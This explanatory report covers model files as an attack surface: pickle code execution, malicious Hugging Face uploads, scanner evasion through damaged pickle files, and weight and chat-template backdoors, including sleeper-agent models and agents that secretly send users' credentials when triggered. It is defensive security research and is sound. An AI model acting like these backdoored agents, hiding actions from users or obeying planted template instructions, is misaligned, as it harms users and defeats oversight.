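# Model Files as an Attack Surface: Weights, Chat Templates, Tokenizers and Model Cards

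## What a downloaded model contains and what reads each file

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without sending data to an outside company. Publishers of these open-weight models mostly use a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face runs the largest one. Each publisher keeps a model's files there in an online folder called a repository. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of every public model repository on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, which counted 3,273,389.

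The download that people often call "the weights" also includes other files, because software cannot use weights on their own. These files specify the shape of the network, how to cut text into pieces and how to lay out a conversation. Together with the weights they make up a model package, and some program or person acts on each file in it. Anyone who can alter a file before the download can affect what that program or person does.

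### The parts and the formats

The configuration is a short list of settings, such as the network's architecture (its design) and number of layers. The weights take up nearly all the disk space. A tokenizer turns text into the numbered units, or tokens, that the model takes as input, and turns the model's output back into text. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. The model card is the page of text and metadata in which the publisher describes the model. Some packages also contain Python files, called remote code, usually because the loading library has no built-in support for the architecture. The library runs these files if the user permits it.

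Weights reach the user in one of several file formats, and three of them matter most here.

Pickle, the oldest of the three formats, is Python's built-in format for serialization, which means writing objects in a program's memory to a file. To rebuild the objects (deserialization), Python follows instructions in the file, and those instructions can call functions. Loading a pickle file can therefore run code that the file's creator chose. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, adopted pickle because it was convenient.

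Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle that stores no executable code. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, each file has a simple header describing the numbers, followed by the numbers themselves.

GGUF followed in August 2023, from the developers of llama.cpp, an inference engine (software that loads and runs models). The ggml project maintains the specification, which calls for a single file containing everything needed to load the model. The file consists of a header, a metadata table, a list of the weight arrays and the arrays themselves, in that order. The metadata includes the tokenizer and the chat template. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* points out that a typical safetensors repository keeps the same material in several small text files. A GGUF file has no equivalent of pickle's function calls, but it normally contains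 one program, the chat template.

Pickle files remain common even though safer formats exist. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 44.9% still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model in no other format. Many publishers who convert to safetensors keep the old pickle file so that older software can still load the model.

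### One chat, from download to first answer

Someone who wants a private chatbot on a laptop might search the Hugging Face hub, read a model card or two, check the download counts and choose a model. On the model's page, they click "Use this model" and pick LM Studio, a desktop application that then offers the download, as Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio* explains. With Ollama, a similar application, they can download and start the model by typing a single command that names the publisher and the repository. If the repository holds several compressed versions, the user doesn't have to choose one, because Hugging Face supplies a common four-bit version by default.

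Both applications hand the file to llama.cpp. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports that Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects do the same. The engine first reads the header and metadata, which give the architecture and the size of each array, and allocates memory to match. A false value in them can corrupt memory if the engine fails to check it, so even a format without executable content depends on a sound loader. The engine then loads the weights and builds the tokenizer from the token list in the metadata.

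When the user types a message, the engine runs the chat template over the conversation to produce one long text. The tokenizer splits this text into numbered tokens, which the engine passes through the model's layers. The layers produce a probability for every possible next token. The engine picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. The tokenizer converts the chosen tokens back into text for the user to read. The template runs again each time the user replies.

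All this happens inside an ordinary program that the user started. Unless the engine runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, it can generally open any file the user can open and connect to the same networks. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises users to run untrusted models only in isolation, such as in a container or virtual machine, but someone who downloaded a model by clicking a button on a web page has probably never seen this advice. The policy leaves isolation to the user and does not count the danger of running an untrusted model without it as a vulnerability in llama.cpp.

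A developer is more likely to load the package with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, which works in a slightly different order. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library reads the configuration to select the right kind of model, builds that model with random weights, and then loads the real weights, using safetensors files if they exist. If the architecture is custom, the user must set an option before the library will run the package's own Python files, which then have the same access to the machine as the developer's own program. Hugging Face recommends loading such models from one exact revision of the repository, because the publisher could change the code later.

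### What a chat template does to a conversation

The table uses a short exchange about shoes from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* to show what the chat template does. It describes in words the template's markers, which are really short codes.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Before the template | Three separate messages, each with a role: "Hi there!" (user); "Hi there, how can I help you today?" (assistant); "I'm looking for a new pair of shoes." (user) |
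| After the template | One continuous text: *user's turn begins* Hi there! *turn ends; assistant's turn begins* Hi there, how can I help you today? *turn ends; user's turn begins* I'm looking for a new pair of shoes. *turn ends; assistant's turn begins; empty reasoning section* |

The template added the last two items, and both affect the answer. A model only continues text, so without a marker that opens the assistant's turn, it may continue the user's message, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns. This model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and the empty reasoning section, which is already closed, makes it skip that step. These additions are useful and harmless, but they show how easily a template can give the model text that the user never sees.

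The engine cannot infer the right layout on its own. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that share a base model but use different markers. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers. Templates now lay out tool descriptions, reasoning, images and audio as well as turn markers. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, by NobodyWho's count.

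Most of these programs are written in Jinja2, a templating language with loops and conditions, so every engine needs an interpreter for it. Transformers uses the original Python library, while llama.cpp has its own implementation that doesn't use Python. The choice of interpreter affects how much of the host computer a hostile template could reach. According to a Hugging Face description from when its hub had only 45,000 GGUF models, Ollama instead compares the template in the file with a list of common ones and selects a match. A publisher can override that choice with a separate template file, and can add another file with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages.

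### Two kinds of harm

A malicious file can run code on the host, the computer that loads it, or it can change the model's behaviour without affecting the host. Most of what is known about attacks on model packages concerns one of these two kinds, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

Attacks on the host resemble ordinary malware. A pickle file can call a harmful function as it loads, the package's Python files can run malicious code, or a malformed header can exploit a flaw in the engine. The attack can succeed before the model answers any questions. A sandbox limits the damage, and a data-only weight format removes one of the main routes of attack.

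An attacker can change a model's behaviour while every program works as designed. They can train the weights to give bad answers on one subject, add an instruction to the chat template, or edit the tokenizer so that the words on the screen differ from the ones the model produced. Safetensors does not protect against malicious weights, because they are still just numbers. A sandbox around the engine does not help a person who believes a false answer.

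The separation between changing a model's behaviour and running malicious code weakens when the model is part of an agent, a system that lets a model use tools such as a browser or a command line. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the template and got agents to misuse their tools. The file ran no code outside the template interpreter; the agents took the harmful actions with access they already had. A change in behaviour can therefore do as much harm as malware.

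| File | What reads it | When | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A person or agent choosing a model; the hub's search | Before download | False claims lead to the choice of a bad package |
| Configuration | Loading library or inference engine | At the start of loading | Code on the host, through remote code or a loader flaw; altered settings |
| Remote code | Python | During loading, if the user permits it | Code on the host |
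| Pickle weights | Python's deserializer | During loading | Code on the host; changed behaviour |
| Safetensors weights | Safetensors loader | During loading | Changed behaviour |
| GGUF file | llama.cpp and applications that use it | During loading; its template and tokenizer again at each message | Changed behaviour; code on the host through a loader flaw |
| Tokenizer | Tokenizer library or inference engine | At every message and every answer | Changed input or output |
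| Chat template | Template interpreter | At every message | Hidden instructions; code on the host if the interpreter is unrestricted |

### Why the copy often comes from someone else

The laptop user in the example probably did not download the model maker's original files, which are too big. A model with eight billion weights, at 16 bits each, needs about 16 gigabytes of memory just to load. At four bits each, the same weights need about four gigabytes plus some overhead, which many laptops can spare.

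This kind of compression is called quantization. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes GGUF's usual method, which splits the weights into small blocks. The file stores one scale for each block and a low-precision whole number for each weight, and the engine multiplies the two to get back roughly the original value. Rounding loses information, but whoever makes the copy can reduce the loss by running the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, then rounding those more carefully.

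Model makers typically release only the full-precision weights, according to Fogel and colleagues. Volunteers produce the GGUF files, often within days. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models whose publishers have removed the refusals, describes this conversion as the step that makes a "published" model "deployable". Each original in that study had on average 2.4 compressed copies made by other people. Other people had made roughly 1,800 such copies of one account's 192 originals, and these would survive if the hub removed the account.

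Repackaging is also the norm in other surveys. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models among them, 61 were available from at least two publishers, and the median for those was three publishers. Liu and Tsai's sample of 198 popular repositories came from 61 publishers. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how quantization affects models, used seven GGUF repositories, only one of which belonged to the model's maker. These figures don't measure the share of all downloads that come from third parties, but a user who picks a popular GGUF file has a good chance of getting one published by a third party.

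Liu and Tsai note that the person who quantizes a model usually also supplies their own full-precision conversion and calibration data, along with the tokenizer, template and metadata that go into the file. The original maker's signature does not cover this quantized copy. GGUF has optional fields for the source and for the name of the person who quantized the model, but these are plain text that the publisher fills in.

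A difference between two copies of a model is also weak evidence of tampering, because legitimate copies differ too. Wang and Buyya found 738 cases in which several publishers offered the same model at the same compression setting. In 724 of them (98.1%), the publishers shared no identical file. Different calibration data or a different order of metadata is enough to change the bytes.

Some copies do not work. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 code-capable versions of models in Ollama's official library and found seven that each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights and got exact matches, so nobody had tampered with those five files. They failed because the compression was too crude for such small models. Neither the library's pages nor the files' metadata recorded any test of whether the models functioned. This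 is not direct evidence about malicious models, but a distribution system that lets through a model unable to write a one-line function is unlikely to catch one that misbehaves only rarely.

Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, and put GGUF's share of quantized distributions there at about 89.5%. That is roughly ten files per repository, which fits the habit of publishing one model at many levels of compression. Across these repositories they found only 3,130 distinct chat templates. Most publishers evidently copy an existing template, and there are few enough distinct ones that a determined team could inspect them all.

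## Weight files that run code when they are loaded

Almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use the pickle format, according to Kellas and colleagues. Pickle's ordinary features let an attacker run code when someone loads the model, so the attacker doesn't need to find a bug in the loading software.

### How reading a file turns into running code

A pickle file contains instructions for building an object in memory, whereas most data formats describe their contents. An image file, for example, lists the colours of its pixels, and the program that opens it determines what to do with them. Python's pickle reader carries out a pickle file's instructions in order, keeping intermediate results in a pile called a stack. Many instructions only add a number or a piece of text to the stack. At the stop instruction, the reader returns the top item to the program that opened the file.

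Two other kinds of instruction make pickle dangerous. One names a Python function or class, which the reader then imports. The other calls an imported function with values from the pile and puts the result back on top. Harmless files need these instructions too, because plain values are not enough to rebuild some objects. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that keeps its weight arrays in a separate file. When a user saves a model, the library specifies a function to read the arrays back in. Pickle writes the function's name and the location of the arrays into the pickle file, and the reader calls the function whenever someone loads the model.

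The program that loads the file relies only on what the file contains. If someone replaces a function's name in the file with the name of one that runs operating-system commands, the program imports and calls that function instead. An attacker can also add a call and leave the rest of the file unchanged. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) added a harmless command to the file for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and kept the instructions that rebuild the network.

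The code runs while the file is still loading. Inspecting the model after it loads is therefore too late to prevent this, and an error partway through loading does not undo what has already run.

Very little of a large model file needs to be pickle for this to work. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that PyTorch saves a model by default as an archive of several files. The numbers are stored in separate files that contain no instructions, and one pickle file describes how to put them together. A download of several gigabytes can be almost entirely inert and still contain a few hundred bytes that determine what happens to the computer. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs".

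### Why machine learning adopted pickle and kept it

Security researchers have warned about pickle since at least 2011, before most of today's machine-learning software existed. Developers used it anyway because it can save almost any Python object with very little effort. Someone who pauses a long training run needs to save the weights, the settings, the current state of the training process and perhaps some custom objects. Casey and colleagues note that a PyTorch file can hold all of this, whereas safetensors stores only the arrays. Other Python tools that extend pickle have the same weakness, including joblib, which is commonly used to save scikit-learn models.

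Kellas and colleagues measured pickle use on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, up to March 2025, and found that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising. Repositories that offered models only as pickle files accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but these are much weaker evidence of how often people load pickles, since Transformers chooses the safetensors file when it finds both.

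Large language models are less exposed to this risk because the major developers now release their weights as safetensors or GGUF. But other people reintroduce pickle when they adapt those models. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose repositories contained an extra pickle file with the training settings. A user who checks only the format of the weights would miss that file.

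### Two discoveries on Hugging Face

Hugging Face allows pickle files but scans them with a tool called Picklescan, which looks for functions listed as dangerous, and displays a warning when it finds any. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on the hub that contained malicious code but carried no warning. Loading either would have opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine. ReversingLabs named the technique "nullifAI".

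The researchers thought that unusual packaging had probably kept Picklescan from flagging the two models. When they unpacked the files, they also found a more general weakness. Both pickle files were damaged at a point after the harmful instructions. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python's reader skips this check and carries out instructions until it reaches one it cannot carry out, by which time the harmful code has run.

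ReversingLabs tested this by making two harmless files, one valid and one damaged, that would each write a short text file to disk when loaded. Picklescan warned about the valid file. It reported an error on the damaged one without mentioning the dangerous function. When the researchers loaded the damaged file, Python also gave an error, but the code had already written the text file.

ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to identify threats in damaged files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports that, judging by screenshots of the deleted repositories, the models had been there for more than eight months.

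It is unclear whether anyone meant to use them. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new method, partly because they didn't imitate any popular model. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them as packaged. However, JFrog, a security company that counted malicious models on the hub in 2024, pointed out that security researchers usually put harmless demonstrations in their test files. These two would have given a stranger control of the machine. ReversingLabs reported no victims.

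*From .pth to p0wned*, a report by the security company Rapid7 last updated in July 2026, describes what looks much more like an ordinary criminal operation. One Hugging Face account had uploaded several PyTorch files that ran system commands when loaded. The commands downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. In one case the trojan was stored in the same Hugging Face repository as the fake models, so the victim's machine would have fetched it from a site that many companies allow. The trojan connected to its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that hid the operator's server. It was built with VShell, a framework that began as a tool for authorised security tests. Rapid7 notes that suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have used VShell in other attacks, but it does not attribute these files to anyone.

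Rapid7's list of files also shows that the attacker put little effort into disguising them. The three malicious PyTorch files it describes in detail were 495 bytes, 495 bytes and about 1.5 kilobytes, which is too small for any useful language model. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about the files when Rapid7 looked at them. These signs might well have put off a person who glanced at the page, but an automated script that simply downloads a repository by name and loads it would not have checked for them.

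### Why a list of forbidden functions is never complete

The repair to Picklescan closed the gap for damaged files, but the scanner still relies on a list of forbidden functions. A scanner of this kind can miss any dangerous function that nobody thought to list. Python has a very large number of functions, and every library a user installs adds more. Some look harmless but call a dangerous function internally, and others load further files that the scanner has not examined. ReversingLabs reported that the security company Checkmarx had already found functions that could run code and were missing from Picklescan's list.

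Making the list longer would flag more harmless models, because they use some of the same functions. Kellas and colleagues describe a model from the flair library that finds names of people and places in English text and has over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of its imports as suspicious. The researchers had to read the model's instructions and then flair's source code to satisfy themselves that it was safe, which few users would do for every download.

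The same researchers tested two scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. ModelScan, which examines the file without loading it, missed nine of the malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of the harmless ones. Five of the nine used functions that were not on its list of functions to flag. Three more brought in their harmful code from elsewhere during loading, so examining the file alone could not reveal it. The ninth would not have run its code under normal loading. ModelTracer, which loads the model and monitors what it does, raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 malicious models, mostly because its list covers four kinds of system activity and leaves out reading and writing files.

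These results probably overstate how well the scanners work. Scanners had originally found 82 of the 84 malicious models, and the researchers built the other two, so the sample could not have included a malicious model that no scanner has ever caught. Other researchers have since automated the search for dangerous functions that such lists omit.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

A loader can instead use a list of permitted functions and refuse everything else. If the list omits a function that a harmless model needs, that model will not load, but the omission does not let an attacker in. PyTorch added such a loader, called "weights only", in version 1.13 in November 2022. It accepts the functions and classes needed to rebuild plain tables of weights and some other simple types, and it cannot import anything new while it reads the file.

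For two years this protection was optional. PyTorch's developers began warning in version 2.4 that they would turn it on by default, and did so in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki illustrated the danger with a recent incident in which an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, attacked large training runs by methods that included putting malicious code into saved models. The attacker was an insider and no public hub was involved, so a rule of loading only files from inside the company would not have helped.

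The restricted loader blocked all 84 malicious models in the test by Kellas and colleagues, but it also blocks many harmless files. The researchers were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function that the loader does not permit. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a single month. Only 36 functions were responsible. Most were ordinary, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

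When a model fails to load, PyTorch's error message tells the user that they can add the missing function to the permitted list or turn the restriction off, but should do either only if they trust the source. The user then has to judge whether the source is trustworthy, which the loader was supposed to make unnecessary. PyTorch also recommends turning the restriction off for old files that contain a whole saved model instead of a table of weights.

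Often the user never sees the message, because a library has already turned the restriction off. The flair library does this because its models would not load otherwise. A developer who calls flair's loading function therefore gets the unrestricted pickle reader, even on the latest version of PyTorch. A little-known PyTorch environment setting forces restricted loading everywhere in a program, including places where a library has turned it off. Models like flair's then fail to load, which at least forces someone to decide what to do about them.

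The restricted loader has also had serious flaws. The best known is CVE-2025-32434 (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws). In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025) of Alibaba Cloud describe how they found it. PyTorch's documentation said that restricted loading was safe, and nobody had seriously challenged this for years. Zhou and Song noticed that the restricted loader still accepted files in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's program along with its weights. They found several weaknesses in the code that handles TorchScript and used them to run their own commands.

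OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and was fixed in 2.6.0. Restricted loading became the default in that same release, so anyone who got it by default also got the fix. The people at risk were careful users who had turned the restriction on by hand in an older version and believed it was enough.

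A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader did not properly check some instructions or verify that an array's declared size matched the data in the file. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code that way. Zhou also found this flaw, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

Inga Cherny of the network security company Cato Networks reported the same kind of mismatch to PyTorch's security team on December 23, 2025. The team closed the report as out of scope on January 29, 2026, two days after the advisory about Zhou's discovery appeared. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) treats the problem as an unfixed vulnerability in the restricted loader. Cherny's description is so similar to that of Zhou's discovery that version 2.10.0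 may well have fixed the problem, but Cherny does not mention that version.

Fixes also take time to reach users. Debian's page on the January flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*, lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One of those packages is version 1.13.1, which is too old to use restricted loading by default.

Programs built around PyTorch have had similar problems:

- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a flaw in the part of Transformers that trains models. It loaded one file, which stores the state of the random number generator, without asking for restricted loading. This mattered mainly with PyTorch versions before 2.6, where the unrestricted reader was the default. The file has nothing to do with the weights, so safetensors weights would not have helped.
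- Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports a flaw in Hugging Face's library of image models that let a malicious file run code. Version 1.0.26 fixed it.
- stable-diffusion.cpp, an image generator written in C and C++, has its own pickle reader. OSV's *CVE-2026-47750* (2026) describes a memory error in how that reader handled the instruction that names a function. Avoiding Python's reader did not make the file safe to open.

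Restricted loading is still worth having despite these flaws, because it forces an attacker to find a bug that has not been fixed on the victim's machine. An attacker needs no bug to exploit the unrestricted reader, and no update will change that. PyTorch's documentation warns that restricted loading does not stop a file from crashing or overloading a program, and that memory corruption may still be possible. The page for the loading function, *torch.load*, still says, "Never load data from an untrusted source."

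### PickleBall and lists made for each library

The restricted loader rejects so many harmless models because it applies one short list to every library. PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each kind of model. It relies on the fact that a harmless pickle file needs to call only what rebuilds the model, which the library's source code largely determines.

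PickleBall starts from the definition of the model's class in the library. It finds the types of object the class contains, then the types those contain, and so on until there are no new ones. It also records the functions needed to restore each type. This produces a list of everything a file may name and a list of what it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, the first list had between 767 and 1,816 entries and the second had at most 64. A modified pickle reader enforces both lists while the model loads.

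Python makes this kind of analysis imprecise, because a program can attach new types of object to a model after creating it. When PickleBall finds an unfamiliar name, it therefore replaces the object with an inert stand-in and raises an error only if something later tries to use the stand-in. A leftover record of the training settings, for example, need not prevent a model from working.

The 252 harmless models in the test came from Hugging Face, and each had at least 100 downloads a month. PickleBall loaded 201 of them (79.8%), and they produced the same outputs as when loaded with the ordinary reader. It also stopped all 84 malicious models. The table compares it with the other tools in the study.

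| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions, without loading the file | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | List of forbidden system activity, while loading the file | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One list of permitted functions | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | A list of permitted functions for each library | 84 | 201 |

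The restricted loader rejected 95 of the 252 harmless models in this test, or 37.7%, compared with its 15.4% failure rate across popular repositories. The test was harder because the researchers chose libraries that define their own types of model. PickleBall's advantage on a typical download would be smaller than the table suggests.

PickleBall's advantage came entirely from four libraries whose models the restricted loader could not open at all. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models from flair and 10 of 14 from PyAnnote, which processes speech. It loaded only 19 of 63 from two versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. Those 44 failures, out of 51 in total, occurred because the files referred to the same function by different names. PickleBall also failed on two speech models that the restricted loader had opened.

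PickleBall's perfect score against 84 malicious models may not hold against attackers who target it. Two of the models were built to get past scanners, but none were built to get past PickleBall. An attacker who knew which functions it permits could try to combine them into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge this but say they know of no such attack against PickleBall or PyTorch's loader.

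PickleBall took at most 30 seconds to analyse a library, which it has to do only when the library changes, and it made loading about 2.6% slower on average. Manual work is more of a problem than speed, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their tool could analyse them. They would like each library's maintainers to publish the list with every new version, so that users would not have to run the analysis themselves.

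### Safetensors and what it leaves out

A safetensors file contains only a header and numbers, so it cannot contain a function call, and the loader needs no list of permitted or forbidden functions. According to PyTorch, the loader also rejects headers larger than 100 megabytes so that a malformed file cannot use up the computer's memory.

Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, had the format audited early on. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the library did not properly check the header against the size of the data, so a file with extra material added would still count as valid. An attacker could have used this to make a file that was valid in two formats at once. Two programs could then have read the same file as two different models, and a company might have tested one and used the other. This weakness matters to anyone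 who relies on testing, but it is far less serious than a format that runs commands by design.

The format has since become a shared standard. On April 8, 2026, it moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also hosts PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that the danger of pickle was an acceptable risk when the field was young, but not once sharing models became central to it.

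Old pickle files still need to be converted, which normally means loading them. Hugging Face offered a service that did this for users. The security company HiddenLayer found that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over the service during conversion, The Hacker News reported. The attacker could then pose as the conversion bot and propose changes to any repository on the hub, or tamper with other models that people submitted for conversion. A conversion service therefore needs more isolation than most tools.

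Safetensors also protects only the file that uses it, so a pickle file elsewhere in the repository, or remote code, is still a risk. Because the format holds only arrays, people who want to save the state of a training run still need another format for part of it. Someone who only wants to run a model can easily work within these limits by downloading only the safetensors file and the small text files that go with it.

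### Keras, TorchScript and ONNX

Formats other than pickle can also carry programs. Keras, another framework for building neural networks, has Lambda layers, which let developers insert their own functions into a network. Models saved in the older H5 format can include such a layer, and a malicious one runs its code on the victim's machine. Casey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Keras versions above 2.13 require the function's definition to be in the program that loads the model. An attacker then has to persuade the victim to run a loading script as well as download the model. This is harder but still feasible, because model cards routinely include scripts to copy.

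TorchScript files contain a program so that a model can run without Python. The flaw that Zhou and Song found has been fixed, but researchers are still examining the format. The Comparitech newsletter item *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 that showed TorchScript files could reach a memory flaw even with restricted loading turned on. An organisation that doesn't need TorchScript can reasonably refuse such files.

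Casey and colleagues also class ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as unsafe. Their attack hides a command in the file's descriptive metadata, and the victim must then extract the command and run it. Almost any file that can hold text would be unsafe by that standard. Kellas and colleagues make the more measured claim that ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel format permit operations that an attacker could abuse in specific settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack through either.

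## Weights altered to change behaviour or to hide files

Safetensors guarantees only that loading a file runs no code. Checking the layout of the numbers does not reveal whether they came from honest training or from an attacker. Malware scanners don't help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model with poisoned weights runs no malicious code, because it has learned the harmful behaviour.

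### One false fact in a copied model

In 2023 the startup Mithril Security altered a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the model named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions much as before. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin explain that they used Rank-One Model Editing, a published method for changing what a model states about one subject. The method adds a small correction to one table of weights, which barely changes how the model processes inputs unrelated to that subject.

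Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and the altered model on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and the models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks would not keep such a model off a hub. They are probably right, but this test is weak evidence for it, because the edit concerned the moon landing, which ToxiGen doesn't cover. A history quiz that asked about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but nobody can write a quiz that covers every fact an attacker might choose.

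Mithril uploaded the model under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done. Mithril was about to launch a product for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the danger.

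Such edits now require much less expertise. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an inexpensive language model plan and make hidden changes to three small open models, at an average cost of $1.74 per attempt.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Mithril's model gave its false answer to anyone who asked the question. A backdoor is harder to notice because it stays inactive until the input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained backdoors into models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave another. Others were helpful unless the prompt contained a particular tag, which made them repeat a hostile sentence.

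The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: training the models on examples of good answers, rewarding good answers, and searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour in order to train against it. In their summary of this work in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that none of these removed the backdoors and that the third made them harder to detect. Training corrects only behaviour that occurs during training, so if the trigger never appears, there is no bad answer to correct. Training against other prompts can also teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely.

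Someone who downloads a backdoored model therefore can't rely on fine-tuning it (training it further) on their own data to remove the backdoor. More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

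Detection also improved in 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the sleeper-agent models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99% for these probes, meaning that a probe ranked a random triggered input above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes needed no examples of the trigger during training, but they can only catch a backdoor when a triggering input arrives, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking a download.

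Backdoors can do more damage when the model is an agent. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that carried out the user's request and, when the trigger was present, also sent the user's credentials elsewhere. The agents sent the credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned it. The larger agents' average score across 18 benchmarks was within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. High scores and honest-looking replies therefore did not show that these agents were safe.

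### Code that alters the model as it loads

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes Sleepy Pickle, a 2024 attack in which code in a pickle file alters the model in memory. Most attackers would use such code to take over the computer instead. Altering the model has an advantage because the model is certain to be present, whereas an attacker rarely knows what kind of computer will load the file, and a sandbox or firewall may block an ordinary attack.

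Trail of Bits gave three demonstrations. The first changed a small share of the weights in GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that it recommended a dangerous flu remedy. The additions increased the file's size by less than 0.1%. The second demonstration recorded users' private data and returned it when a document contained a secret word, and the third added malicious links to summaries of web pages. Both changed the program around the model and left the weights unchanged. The demonstrations showed that the method works, but Trail of Bits did not measure how often it succeeds.

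The altered weights exist only in memory, so comparing the stored weights with the original maker's would not reveal the change. An inspector could still find the instructions that alter them in the pickle file, but that file need not be the one that holds the weights. Any malicious pickle file loaded into the same program could alter the model, including a leftover file of training settings like the ones Kellas and colleagues found beside newer models.

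Trail of Bits recommended safetensors and dismissed both scanners and restricted loaders as ineffective against a determined attacker. In a later test by Kellas and colleagues, however, PyTorch's restricted loader stopped every malicious model. Sleepy Pickle depends on the same kind of function call as other pickle attacks, so that loader should stop it too, provided it is up to date and nobody has turned it off.

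### Backdoors in the computational graph

A model's answer depends on its weights and on its computational graph, the ordered list of operations that the software performs with those weights. With safetensors or GGUF, the loading library or engine normally builds the graph from its own code. Some other formats, such as ONNX, store the graph in the model file, where an attacker can add operations to it.

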